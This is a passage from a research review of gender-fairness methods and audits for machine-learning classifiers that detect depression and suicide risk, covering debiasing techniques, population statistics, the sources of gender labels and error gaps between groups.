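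The adversary received the model's output but not its hidden features. To target equalized odds, the researchers also gave the adversary each person's true label. If it could then predict sex better than from the true label alone, the model's scores must have differed by sex among people with the same label. To target equal opportunity, a developer would train the adversary only on people with the condition. A network could satisfy either criterion and still have plenty of gender information in its shared layer.

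Let M be the gradient of the main loss and G the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the model's weights. Training moves the weights against

M − proj_G(M) − αG

The middle term removes the part of M that lies along G, so that learning the main task doesn't also help the adversary. The last term makes the adversary worse, with strength α. For example, if M = (1, 1) and G = (1, 0), the expression equals (−α, 1). A small step in the opposite direction raises the adversary's loss and still lowers the main loss, as long as α is less than 1.

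Zhang and colleagues tested the method on census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model was a logistic regression with sex as one of its inputs. In the table, recall is the share of high earners whom the model identified.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners identified | 325 of 590 | 327 of 590 | 2,062 of 3,256 | 1,840 of 3,256 |
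| Recall | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.633 | 0.565 |
| False positive rate | 0.025 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.070 |

After training, neither rate differed significantly between the sexes, and overall accuracy had fallen only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But recall became equal almost entirely because the model identified 222 fewer men. It identified only two more women. In suicide screening, a model could satisfy equal opportunity in the same way, by missing more people in the group with higher recall. Equal rates alone don't show whether recall fell in that group or rose in the other.

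A simulation in the same paper, where the goal was equal average predictions, shows that fairness can require a model to use the protected attribute. Ordinary training gave the attribute a weight of 0.7. The attribute also raised the model's other input, so adversarial training changed the weight to −0.6 to cancel that effect. Clear gender features could similarly help a network correct for differences in how men and women write if its training rewarded the correction, but an ordinary gender side task does not reward it.

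Elazar and Goldberg trained an adversary to guess gender from the network's hidden features, using the gradient reversal described earlier. The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% during training, which suggested that the gender information was gone. But when they froze the network and trained a new probe of the same design on the same data, it correctly identified gender for 58.5% of tweets, only slightly below the 60.1% for a network trained without the adversary. Accuracy on the main task fell from 77.5% to 75.6% with adversarial training.

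Stronger adversaries removed more gender information. When the researchers increased the adversary's weight by half, the new probe's accuracy was 54.9%, and main-task accuracy stayed the same. Using five adversaries reduced the probe's accuracy to 54.1%, but main-task accuracy dropped to 74.3%. With ten adversaries, the model could not learn the main task. In a similar experiment with race, the surviving information was associated with rarer words, which training had updated less often. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for finding shortcuts in medical-image models, cites more recent evidence that directions associated with bias can persist even after researchers project them out of the features.

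The adversary's own score doesn't prove that gender information has been removed. Elazar and Goldberg prove that complete removal would guarantee equalized odds in their balanced data, but they do not report error rates for men and women. When a condition is more common in one gender, removing all gender information must also remove some information about the condition, because features that perfectly identified the condition would reveal something about gender.

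### Subtracting the effect of gender

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, tried to correct a model's predictions without changing its features. They used gender as an input, along with voice recordings from DAIC-WOZ, the interview collection in which Qureshi and colleagues had tested a gender side task.

Their system has two parts. One sees only gender and produces a score a. The other sees gender and voice features and produces a score b. During training, the system combines them as log σ(a + b), where σ is the sigmoid function. At prediction, it subtracts an estimate of what gender alone contributes:

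log σ(a + b) − log σ(a + k)

Here k is a learned constant that replaces b when the system has no information about the person. The difference is meant to be the part of the prediction that doesn't come directly from gender. The calculation is counterfactual because it compares the real prediction with one for an imagined case in which the system never received the voice.

In the training data, 38% of the women and 24% of the men were depressed, so gender helped to predict depression. In the test data, the shares were almost equal, at 7 of 24 women and 7 of 23 men. After correction, F1 for the first of two models rose from 0.582 to 0.654 for men but fell from 0.644 to 0.631 for women. For the second model, F1 rose from 0.775 to 0.808 for men and from 0.772 to 0.798 for women.

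Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to better use of signs of depression in the voice. They don't publish the underlying counts, but only one set fits their figures for F1, accuracy and the share of people flagged. These counts, calculated for the table below, show a less favorable result.

| Model and group | Depressed people flagged, before | Depressed people flagged, after | Others flagged, before | Others flagged, after |
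|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, women | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 6 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| First model, men | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Second model, women | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| Second model, men | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

With the correction, the first model identified two more depressed men and two fewer depressed women. Its accuracy rose from 68.1% to 70.2% because it classified one more person correctly, as did the second model. The correction made both models flag men more often and women less often, much as using separate thresholds for men and women would.

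The correction also went too far: the first model had flagged women 2.6 times as often as men, and the corrected version flagged men 1.4 times as often as women. The formula may partly explain this. Suppose gender alone gives a woman a depression score of 0.5 and a man −0.5, their voices both give b = 1, and k = 0. Although their voices give the same evidence, the woman scores higher without the correction (−0.20 against −0.47) and the man scores higher with it (0.50 against 0.27).

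This method also benefits from a test set in which women and men have equal rates of depression, because any use of gender learned from the training data is a mistake there. The same correction could lower accuracy in a clinic where depression is more common in women.

### Fairness losses and transfer between tasks

A more direct approach is to penalize unequal error rates during training. Aguirre and Dredze (2023), in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, asked whether such a penalty could help when the main task has no gender labels. They trained one network on the main task and a second task that had gender labels, and applied the penalty only to the second. Because the two tasks shared layers, the penalty might also benefit the main task.

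Training minimizes the usual loss plus the penalty λε, where λ is a weight and ε compares the rates at which the model gives each prediction to men and women with the same true label. The largest ratio between the two groups' rates is e^ε, so ε = 0 means equalized odds holds exactly, and ε = 0.25 means that, where the groups differ most, one group's rate is 28% higher than the other's.

Two of the experiments used clinical notes from intensive care, one to predict whether a patient would die in hospital and the other to identify 25 medical conditions. None included a mental-health task. In the last row, the fairness loss applies to a different task from the one the network is tested on, so the network learns without gender labels for the tested task.

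| Model | Death: F1 | Death: ε | Conditions: F1 | Conditions: ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | 62.1 | 0.25 | 53.6 | 0.28 |
| Single-task with fairness loss | 65.1 | 0.22 | 52.9 | 0.26 |
| Multitask | 65.6 | 0.17 | 53.3 | 0.27 |
| Multitask, fairness loss on other task | 64.0 | 0.19 | 53.0 | 0.21 |

For medical conditions, the borrowed fairness loss produced the most equal error rates but lowered F1 by 0.6 points. For deaths, the ordinary multitask network was both more accurate and slightly fairer, so the improvement over the single-task network came from the second task, not the gender labels. A side task can therefore change the gap between men and women even when it is unrelated to gender.

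The benefit also depends on training both tasks together. In an experiment on hate speech and race, ε was 0.80 with joint training, 1.42 with the fairness loss in an earlier stage, and 1.58 for an ordinary single-task network. Hung and colleagues also trained their models on gender in a separate first stage, which could be one reason that training had so little lasting effect.

The method still partly depends on gender labels for the main task, because Aguirre and Dredze used them to choose the fairest version of each network. When they instead chose by fairness on the other task, the result was less fair than the single-task network on two of four tasks, including medical conditions, where ε was 0.28 against 0.24 for the single-task network. Even the version chosen with the labels had a larger average recall gap between men and women than the single-task network, 5.9 points against 5.0.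 A lower ε does not guarantee more equal recall, because ε also depends on the other error rates.

### Weighting symptoms separately for men and women

The network in *U-Fair*, by Cheong and colleagues, adds up its predictions for the eight PHQ-8 questions to decide whether a person is depressed. It learns the weight of each question much as Hung and colleagues' models learned to balance their two tasks, but separately for men and women. The loss for question t and gender s is

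Lₜₛ / σₜₛ² + log σₜₛ

where L is the prediction error and σ is a learned number that represents uncertainty. If a question is hard to predict for women, their errors on it count less. On E-DAIC, a larger collection of interviews, the question about tiredness had a weight of 0.91 for women and 0.60 for men, while the one about concentration had 0.61 for women and 0.89 for men.

This could stop noisy answers from distorting the shared features. But it weakens the training signal for symptoms that are hard to detect in one gender, which could be the ones the model most needs to learn. In the table, a recall ratio of 1 means equal recall, and a ratio below 1 means lower recall for women.

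| Data and model | F1 | Recall | Women's recall divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, single-task | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| DAIC-WOZ, multitask with equal weights | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| DAIC-WOZ, weights by question | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.70 |
| DAIC-WOZ, weights by question and gender | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.46 |
| E-DAIC, single-task | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| E-DAIC, multitask with equal weights | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
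| E-DAIC, weights by question | 0.27 | 0.26 | 2.31 |
| E-DAIC, weights by question and gender | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

On DAIC-WOZ, weighting by gender gave the best F1 and recall, but equal weights brought men's and women's recall closer together. On E-DAIC, weighting by gender gave a recall of 0.45 for both men and women. The single-task network had an overall recall of 0.87, and its recall for women was 0.57 times its recall for men. Its recall must therefore have been at least 0.87 for men and about 0.50 for women. The gender-weighted model was fairer by this measure, but it missed more depressed men and more depressed women than the single-task network did.

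Cheong and colleagues emphasize accuracy, which rose from 55% to 90% on E-DAIC, but this gain is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with the published precision and recall. Given those figures, an accuracy of 55% for the single-task network would mean that about 27% of the test group were depressed, while 90% for the gender-weighted network would mean about 9%, yet both networks should have been tested on the same people.

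### Gender labels and the cost in accuracy

All of these methods need gender labels for some of the training data, as a gender side task does. They differ in whether they also need the gender of new people, and in how they affect performance on the main task.

| Method | Training labels | Gender needed for new people? | Main-task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary that reads predictions (Zhang and colleagues) | Sex and the main label for the same people | Yes in the census test, where sex was an input, but the method doesn't require it | Accuracy 86.0% → 84.5% |
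| Adversary that reads features (Elazar and Goldberg) | Gender and the main label for the same people | No | Accuracy 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Counterfactual correction (Hu and colleagues) | Gender and depression for the same people | Yes | Accuracy 68.1% → 70.2% and 80.9% → 83.0% |
| Fairness loss on another task (Aguirre and Dredze) | Gender for the other task, plus labels on the main task to choose a model | No | F1 62.1 → 64.0 for deaths, 53.6 → 53.0 for conditions |
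| Weights by question and gender (*U-Fair*) | Gender and questionnaire answers for the same people | No | F1 0.47 → 0.54 on DAIC-WOZ, 0.51 → 0.45 on E-DAIC |

Borrowing a fairness loss is the most practical of these methods for data like the 2017 Twitter collection, where few controls had a gender label. Researchers could take gender labels from another dataset and use the few they have to choose and test the model.

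The gender experiments here all used two categories. For the Twitter users in Elazar and Goldberg's study, annotators judged gender from names and photographs and discarded unclear cases, so the results can't show how removing gender information affects the people who were left out.

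## Population data: suicide, depression and what a gender label records

How a network uses gender depends partly on how strongly gender and the outcome are correlated in its training data. National statistics show what correlation a network could learn, although they don't test a gender side task or any model. The direction of the correlation depends on which outcome the developer chooses.

### Deaths, attempts and suicidal thoughts

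Far more men than women die by suicide. In the US, 38,977 males and 9,847 females did so in 2024, according to the American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026). In England and Wales, the male rate for 2025 was about three times the female rate, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The US and ONS figures aren't strictly comparable, because the ONS adjusts its rates for age and includes some deaths of undetermined intent.

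Suicidal thoughts and attempts are split much more evenly between men and women. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and addiction services, estimates that 13.9 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2025 and 2.3 million attempted it. Those totals combine men and women, but SAMHSA's *Any Mental Illness or Serious Thoughts of Suicide in the Past Year* (2025) separates them for 2022 to 2024. Butt, Randall and colleagues report results from England's 2023/4 national survey in *Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and non-suicidal self-harm*. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, by Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, counts 833,335 such visits in US hospitals from 2021 to 2025. The ratios below are calculated from the published figures.

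| Outcome | Females | Males | Female-to-male ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide deaths per 100,000, US, 2024 | 5.7 | 23.2 | 0.25 |
| Suicide deaths per 100,000, England and Wales, 2025 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 0.31 |
| Suicidal thoughts in the past year, England | 6.3% | 7.1% | 0.89 |
| Serious suicidal thoughts in the past year, US adults | 5.4% | 5.0% | 1.08 |
| Suicide attempt in the past year, England | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.00 |
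| Suicide attempt ever, England | 8.6% | 6.9% | 1.25 |
| Share of US emergency visits for suspected attempts | 60.3% | 39.5% | 1.53 |

Suicidal thoughts are slightly more common among men in one country and among women in the other, so they are probably about equally common in both sexes. The American Association of Suicidology also gives a ratio of three female suicide attempts to every male attempt, about twice the ratio in the emergency data, but cites no source for it.

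Rates of attempted suicide also vary with age. In the English survey, 12.9% of women aged 16 to 24 had attempted suicide, compared with 8% of men that age and 11.9% of men aged 25 to 34, according to CYP Now's *Nearly one in eight young women and girls have attempted suicide*. In the US, people aged 65 and over account for about 5% of the emergency visits but 21% of suicide deaths. A network trained on attempts would therefore have few examples of the older men who account for a large part of the deaths.

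### Training on attempts to prevent deaths

Suppose a developer trains a model on emergency visits, where women are about 60% of cases, and a health service then uses it to prevent deaths, where women are about 20%. The earlier bell-curve example can show the harm from this mismatch, with the same 1.5-point gap in average scores and the same 10% false positive rate. Assume also that women are half the population and that the text is equally informative about attempts and deaths.

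The most accurate adjustment puts women's scores ln(1.5)/1.5 = 0.27 above men's for suicide attempts, and men's scores ln(4)/1.5 = 0.92 above women's for suicide deaths. The table shows recall among people who die by suicide.

| Adjustment | All deaths | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Fitted to attempts | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Fitted to deaths | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

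The adjustment fitted to attempts ranks men too low, so the model misses 47% of the men who die instead of 41%. The adjustment fitted to deaths finds the most people overall but misses nearly two thirds of the women, which violates equal opportunity. So choosing the right outcome doesn't settle how a model should treat gender.

A gender side task makes either adjustment easier for the network to learn, while matching controls by gender makes the network less likely to learn it. Matching has a drawback here because it also prevents the network from learning that men are more likely to die by suicide.

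Data on suicide attempts also leave out some of the people a prevention program most needs to find. Butt and colleagues point out that surveys exclude people who die at a first attempt, most of whom are male. Collections of Twitter users who declare a past attempt exclude them too. If these men write differently from men who survive, a network trained only on survivors can't learn the difference, whether or not it also predicts gender.

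Suicide attempts can still be the right outcome to predict. Most people who think about or attempt suicide do not die by suicide, and Butt and colleagues argue that suicidal thoughts and self-harm warrant help in their own right. If a model is meant to direct that help, there is no reason for it to rank men far above women.

Labels from care records would add another distortion. Among US adults with serious suicidal thoughts in 2024, 57.6% of women but only 42.6% of men received mental health treatment, according to SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026). Given the rates in the first table, about 3.1% of all women and 2.1% of all men had such thoughts and received treatment. The female-to-male ratio is 1.08 for having serious suicidal thoughts, but about 1.5 for having them and receiving treatment.

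### Why more women have a depression diagnosis

Researchers often say that depression is twice as common in women as in men. *The prevalence and risk of developing major depression* reports a meta-analysis of 95 articles, covering about 1.9 million people, that found roughly that ratio for major depressive episodes. But *A Hypothesis of Gender Differences in Self-Reporting Symptom of Depression* cites a review of community samples from 30 countries that found a ratio of only 1.25.

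A recent US survey falls between the two. Brody and Hughes (2025), in *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults*, counted people as depressed if they scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 questionnaire, and found depression in 16.0% of females and 10.1% of males aged 12 and over, a ratio of 1.6. The gap is especially wide among teenagers. In SAMHSA's *MDE or Serious Thoughts of Suicide in the Past Year among Adolescents* (2025), 26.0% of girls and 9.8% of boys had a major depressive episode in the past year.

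Part of the gap probably reflects a real difference in illness. *Gender Differences in Depression* reports that the gap first appears in adolescence and exists in both richer and poorer countries, though not in every ethnic group. Help-seeking can't fully explain the gap, because Brody and Hughes sampled the general population, not patients.

Differences in help-seeking widen the gap between females and males in clinical data. Among people with depression in the same survey, 43.0% of females and 33.2% of males had received counseling or therapy in the past year. They make up 6.9% of all females and 3.4% of all males, so the female-to-male ratio rises from 1.6 for depression to about 2 for depression with counseling or therapy.

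Men may also disclose less online. *Demographics in Social Media Data for Public Health Research* (Cesare, Grant and colleagues, 2017) reports that 38% of women and 25% of men in a survey of 1,649 Twitter users tweet about their health. If the same difference applied to declaring depression, and men and women used Twitter equally, a true ratio of 1.6 women with depression to every man would make women about 71% of self-declared cases. This rough estimate is close to the 75% found among gender-labeled users with depression in the 2017 data.

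The PHQ-9 may miss some depressed men. Men with depression report more alcohol and drug abuse, risk-taking and poor impulse control than women do, and the questionnaire doesn't ask about these. *Beyond the Heart*, a review of depression in heart surgery patients, cites a study in which the gender gap disappeared once researchers counted symptoms such as irritability, aggression, overwork and substance misuse. However, if men in general report these behaviors more often than women, adding them to a questionnaire will narrow the gap even if the behaviors have nothing to do with depression.

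The same review suggests that men's high suicide rate is a sign of undiagnosed depression. Rates of suicidal thoughts are better evidence for this than the death rate, which also depends on how often attempts are fatal. Men report suicidal thoughts about as often as women but are much less likely to score as depressed. Some of the men with suicidal thoughts may have depression that the questionnaire misses, although people can be suicidal without being depressed.

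Questionnaires could also overstate depression in women. *Revisiting Gender Differences in Somatic Symptoms of Depression* explains that women may report more headaches, back pain and other physical symptoms. Questions about sleep, tiredness and appetite could then raise their scores for reasons other than depression.

### What each explanation means for a fair model

Each of these explanations could produce the same ratio in a training set, but the appropriate model depends on which explanation is correct. If women really are ill more often, a model should give them higher scores on average, even though this tends to lower recall for men, as explained earlier.

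If the difference comes from help-seeking, a model can look fair while missing a larger share of depressed men. At the rates in the US survey, 1,600 of 10,000 women and 1,010 of 10,000 men would have depression, but only 688 of those women and 335 of those men would have had therapy. If the developer uses therapy as the label, a model that flags exactly those 688 women and 335 men has perfect recall for both genders. Measured against the questionnaire, it finds 43% of the depressed women and 33% of the depressed men. Equalizing error rates on the therapy labels can't remove that difference. The developer needs labels that don't depend on care, such as interviews with a random sample of people.

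If questionnaires miss men's symptoms, some depressed men will be labelled healthy, even in a random sample. The network would then learn to treat their angry or reckless posts as signs of health. A gender side task could make this worse by helping the network apply the mistaken rule to men in particular. If the labels came from interviews that cover more symptoms, the side task could instead help the network learn which signs matter for each gender. If questions about physical symptoms overstate depression in women, a fair model should flag fewer women than are labelled depressed.

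More than one explanation is probably right, but how much each contributes is unknown. Before adjusting scores by gender, a developer should test the model against at least two kinds of label, such as clinical diagnoses and interview results.

### Where gender labels come from

A gender side task also needs gender labels. In *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, Larson (2017) examined well-known studies of gender and language and found that hardly any defined gender, and many didn't explain how they had assigned it to people.

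Some gender labels record a stranger's judgment. In the Twitter data that Cesare and colleagues used, three crowd workers examined each profile. The researchers kept only users whose gender had a confidence score of 100%, and dropped any profile the workers had coded as "brand" or "unknown". This left 7,953 users from 20,000 tweets.

Other labels come from names. Cesare and colleagues matched first names to US Social Security records. This method covered about two thirds of users and was 91.7% accurate for them. A combination of methods covered nearly all users and was 82.8% accurate. Both accuracy figures measure agreement with the crowd workers' labels, which may differ from how users would describe themselves.

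A gender label taken from a profile setting is closer to a person's own answer. But Larson points out that readers need to know which options the website offered, how many users left the question blank, and whether some users posed as another gender.

Finally, a gender label can be another model's guess. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, found that the gender data distributed with the 2017 Twitter collection came from a model that was already outdated. These inferred genders are separate from the hand-checked labels that trained the side task. To replace the inferred genders, Aguirre's team built a new model, trained on Twitter users who had stated a gender on a linked blog. It was 83.3% accurate on data like its training data.

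Larson warns against using people's language to assign their gender and then using their language to predict that gender. An earlier study of Twitter called this kind of analysis "a house of mirrors", because research that starts from two categories can only find evidence for those two.

### How wrong labels affect the side task

A wrong label reverses the gender gradient for that person. In the earlier notation, the gender term is λ(q − z)v. Labeling a woman as a man changes z from 1 to 0, so training moves her features toward men's. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, the average gender signal at the start of training is 1 − 2e times as strong as with correct labels. If 83.3% of the labels are correct, e is one sixth and the signal loses a third of its strength, which more training data can make up for.

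Real labeling errors are rarely random. As with the guessed labels in the Reddit experiment, the network learns to repeat the first model's mistakes about people whose wording is unusual for their gender. If the guesses come from the same posts that the network reads, they add no new information about the person, only what the first model learned from other people's data.

Removing uncertain cases can hide this problem. In their main analysis, Aguirre and colleagues kept only users whose demographic labels had a confidence above 95%. They also tried two other labeling methods, and their depression models performed similarly, which is reassuring for their study. But testing a side task only on users with high-confidence labels would leave out many of the people it is most likely to harm.

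Wrong labels also make any recall gap look smaller, and they distort the smaller group's results most. Suppose a test set has 900 women and 300 men with a condition, and one label in six is wrong in each group. The 400 people labeled as men would include 150 women, and a true recall gap of 10 points between men and women would appear as less than 6 points.

### Transgender and nonbinary people

Most of these labels have only two values. Larson cites an estimate of 1.4 million transgender people in the US, and Aguirre and colleagues note that people who don't fit the two categories often have higher rates of depression and other mental health conditions. The national figures above divide people into two groups, so a developer can't use them to estimate the suicide risk of transgender or nonbinary people.

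A two-value gender label can describe a transgender man or woman correctly if that person supplies it, but may be wrong if it is based on an old profile, a former name or the sex on a birth record. A single survey may also use more than one definition. Butt and colleagues, for example, report current rates by gender but trends since 2000 by sex.

Neither value is correct for a nonbinary person, and the effect on training depends on how researchers handle the label. If they assign one of the two values, training pushes the person's features toward that group. If they leave the label blank, the person adds nothing to the gender loss, but the network still learns from everyone else to place each writer somewhere between "man" and "woman". A probability of 0.5 means only that the network rates the two as equally likely, so in the earlier two-phrase example it might apply a mixture of both rules.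 If researchers remove the person from the data, as happened with the "unknown" profiles, the main task also loses an example.

An evaluation table with one row for women and one for men also either omits nonbinary people or counts them in the wrong row. Even with correct labels, there may be too few transgender or nonbinary people to measure recall well. If they made up 5% of the 242 attempters in the 2017 test fold, there would be about 12 of them, and if the model flagged six, a 95% interval for recall would run from 0.25 to 0.75.

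Adding a third value to the side task would do little to solve this, because the network would learn very little from a few dozen examples. It would also train the model to predict who is transgender or nonbinary, which could expose people who have chosen not to tell others.

### Asking people to describe their own gender

Larson calls a participant's own answer the "gold standard" for gender labels, because it respects people's right to define themselves and because most people can be expected to answer truthfully. But a question with only two options excludes some people, the option "other" can be insulting, and a long list of options may reveal that gender is a subject of the study. Free text avoids these problems, but researchers must then group the answers. In an earlier study, Larson used an open text box and received eight different answers, including "Fem" and "Cis Male", then sorted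 them into two groups.

Larson also advises researchers not to use gender unless their question requires it, and accepts checking for bias as a valid reason. These checks need gender labels only for the people in the test set, while a side task also needs them for training. The small gains in experiments so far are a weak reason to collect the extra labels.

Aguirre and colleagues argue that researchers should study the fairness of mental-health software now, even with imperfect labels, because companies already use it to monitor people. They add that researchers should acknowledge the limits of their data. This is a good argument for using inferred gender in an audit, where researchers can estimate how much the errors matter. It is less convincing for a side task, because the model is trained on those errors.

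Collecting self-described gender also creates a privacy risk. Cesare and colleagues warn that combining pieces of anonymous information makes people easier to identify, and that revealing group membership can lead to biased treatment. In a small dataset, a rare gender identity and a suicide attempt could be enough to identify someone. Checking inferred labels can also reduce privacy. To compare their labels with users' names, Aguirre and colleagues had to recover the identities of some people in an anonymized dataset, with permission from the researchers who had collected it.

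A reasonable compromise is to recruit a separate test group and let its members describe their gender in their own words or skip the question. Researchers can store the answers apart from the posts and publish results only for groups large enough to protect individuals' privacy.

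## Audits of mental-health classifiers by gender

Auditors run a finished classifier on people whose gender and diagnosis they know or have estimated, then compare its errors between groups. None of the classifiers audited below had a gender side task. The gaps in their errors between women and men are therefore a baseline for judging networks that have one, but they can't show the effect of adding it.

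### The Twitter users from the 2017 experiment

In the audit closest to the 2017 experiment, Aguirre and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same 1,400 Twitter users who had declared a depression diagnosis and the same 1,400 controls. They repeated the work on an older collection of 475 depressed users and 475 controls. The 2017 data include some users from this older collection.

The classifier was a logistic regression with no side tasks. Its inputs were word frequencies, averaged word vectors, topics, and counts of words in psychological categories such as anger. Adding gender and race as inputs had no significant effect.

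The researchers inferred gender from the tweets with a model that was 83.3% accurate, and their main analysis kept only users with high-confidence predictions. They did the same for race, with a model that was 82.3% accurate. So few users were Asian, Black or Hispanic that the researchers combined them into one group, people of color.

Women were over-represented in both collections. If women and men use Twitter equally and women are 1.9 times as likely to have depression, women should make up about 65% of depressed users, but their actual share was higher. The hand-checked gender labels in the 2017 data also indicate that women were over-represented. Hispanic users were under-represented, and the older collection's training set had no Hispanic men.

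However, the finding about women depends on the labeling method. When the researchers recovered the names of 622 users in the older collection and inferred gender from those, men were over-represented instead. One possible reason is that the main method infers gender from the text of tweets. In these data, women tend to use words such as "I" and "my" more than men, and depressed users generally use them more than controls. A gender model that relies on such words could misclassify some depressed men as women.

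### Gaps that appear only when gender and race are combined

The table shows each group's average F1 score. The rows for all users are rough calculations that assume 10% of each gender are people of color and that F1 scores can be averaged in proportion to group size.

| Data and group | Women | Men | Women's score minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 data, white users | 0.84 | 0.83 | +0.01 |
| 2017 data, users of color | 0.91 | 0.45 | +0.46 |
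| 2017 data, all users (calculated) | 0.85 | 0.79 | +0.06 |
| Older data, white users | 0.77 | 0.74 | +0.03 |
| Older data, users of color | 0.41 | 0.76 | −0.35 |
| Older data, all users (calculated) | 0.73 | 0.74 | −0.01 |

In the 2017 data, the classifier worked about equally well for white women and white men, but its score for men of color was half its score for women of color. An auditor who compared only women with men would see a gap of about 0.06. Comparing only by race would also hide the problem. If three quarters of the users of color were women, their combined score would be about 0.80, close to the 0.84 for white users. Researchers call this kind of gap intersectional because it appears only when they look at two attributes together.

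A gender side task is poorly suited to fixing racial disparities among men because it gives white men and men of color the same label, which provides no direct signal for telling them apart. If most of the labeled men are white, the network mainly learns how white men write and may then apply a rule that doesn't fit men of color.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain, though. The low-scoring group changes from men of color to women of color between two collections that share some users, which suggests that the results depend heavily on a few people. The narrow published interval for men of color (±0.016) appears to describe the average over 100 rounds of training on resampled users, which would make it a poor guide to how much the score would change with different men in the test data. These figures also come from the labeling method that produced the largest gaps of the three that Aguirre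 and colleagues tried.

F1 can exaggerate the difference because it depends on the share of a group that has the condition. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for everyone. Its F1 is 0.86 in a group where 75% of people are depressed and 0.44 in a group where 10% are. Controls in the older collection were matched to cases by age and gender but not by race, so the share of people with the condition may well have differed between racial groups.

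Error rates also appear to have differed. For the 2017 data, the equal opportunity difference averaged 0.18 over the six pairs of groups. Men of color are in three of those pairs, so if the other three groups had identical rates, men of color would have to differ from each of them by 0.36 to produce that average. Random variation in small groups inflates this kind of measure, so the true difference may be smaller. It is also unclear which error the measure reflects, because Aguirre and colleagues describe equal opportunity as a comparison of false positive rates, whereas Hardt and colleagues defined it by recall.

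Differences in language use may be part of the cause. Depressed users in the 2017 data generally used more first-person words than controls, but among men of color there was no such difference. These words therefore give a classifier less evidence of depression in those men.

### What balancing the data changed

Aguirre and colleagues then tested whether changing the mix of users in the training data would close the gaps. They trained classifiers on versions of the 2017 data that matched estimated depression rates in the US population, and on a version with equal numbers from each group. Two sets of US estimates gave nearly the same results, so the table shows only one.

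| Group | Original data | Matched to US depression rates | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of color | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of color | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Matching the US rates raised the score for men of color by 0.11 and lowered the scores for white women and white men by 0.09 each. With equal numbers, the score for men of color rose by only 0.03, which is within the margin of error, while every other group's score fell by between 0.09 and 0.15. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 0.46 to 0.34, but three quarters of that change came from a lower score for women of color.

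The version with equal numbers considerably improved one of the researchers' two fairness measures, the equal opportunity difference, which fell from 0.18 to 0.12. The equalized odds difference barely moved, from 0.13 to 0.12, although the researchers describe the improvement on both measures as considerable.

Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in voice recordings when they cut their training data to 19 people per group. For the first of their two models, F1 rose by 0.007 for men and fell by 0.047 for women. Some of the loss in both studies probably comes from having less data. In another experiment, Aguirre and colleagues gradually enlarged the training set and found that scores for small groups kept rising after they had run out of new people from those groups, because data from other groups still improved the classifier. Yet its errors remained higher for people of color than for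 white users when each group supplied the same number of people, so group size can't fully explain the gap.

### Self-declared gender on Reddit

Three of the same researchers also worked on *Towards Understanding the Role of Gender* (Sherman, Harrigian and colleagues, 2021), an audit that avoids guessing gender from text. The team collected posts from the Reddit forums AskMen and AskWomen, where many users display a tag stating their gender. They identified 15,140 men and 11,241 women this way, then gathered everything those users had posted on Reddit in 2019. They counted anyone who had posted in the depression forum as depressed. They then removed those posts, along with terms that people commonly use to disclose a disorder, so that the classifier could not rely on them.

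They trained one logistic regression on men and another on women, neither with a gender side task, and tested each model on both genders. The paper doesn't name the performance measure. Its text doesn't say which pair of scores belongs to which model, so in the table, the first pair is assumed to come from the model trained on men.

| Training data | Score on men | Score on women |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.770 | 0.702 |
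| Women | 0.758 | 0.707 |

Both models did better on men. Sherman and colleagues also judged from the score distributions that the models flagged too many women who weren't depressed. But with about 308 men and 265 women in the test sets, a gap of 0.068 is less than two standard errors if the measure behaves like accuracy, so it could be due to chance.

The comparison between rows matters more for side tasks because it tests the earlier argument that the same words can mean different things in men's and women's posts. Sherman and colleagues found, for example, that "my mum" was a sign of depression in men and of its absence in women, while "my son" had the opposite pattern. They suggest that such words explain why the models did worse on women. But training on women raised women's score by only 0.005, and training on men raised men's by 0.012. If such words were the main reason, the gain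 for women should have been much larger. Separate models are the most direct way to give each gender its own rule, so these small gains are a reason to expect little from a gender side task on posts like these, although a neural network might make better use of gender than these simple models.

Wrong labels may explain some of the gap. Sherman and colleagues point out that people also post in the depression forum to get help for a friend or relative. If women do this more often than men, more of the women in the data have the wrong label, and any classifier would appear to do worse on them.

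### Emotion tools and men's posts

The largest audit tested classifiers of emotions rather than diagnoses. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where people share how they feel and tag each post with a mood. The people who wrote the posts supplied both the gender and the emotion labels. The researchers tested 18 tools, nine based on word lists or smaller neural networks and nine large language models. They tested each tool on 23 classes (16 moods, five broader emotions, and positive and negative sentiment), for a total of 414 combinations. They describe no gender side task in any of the tools.

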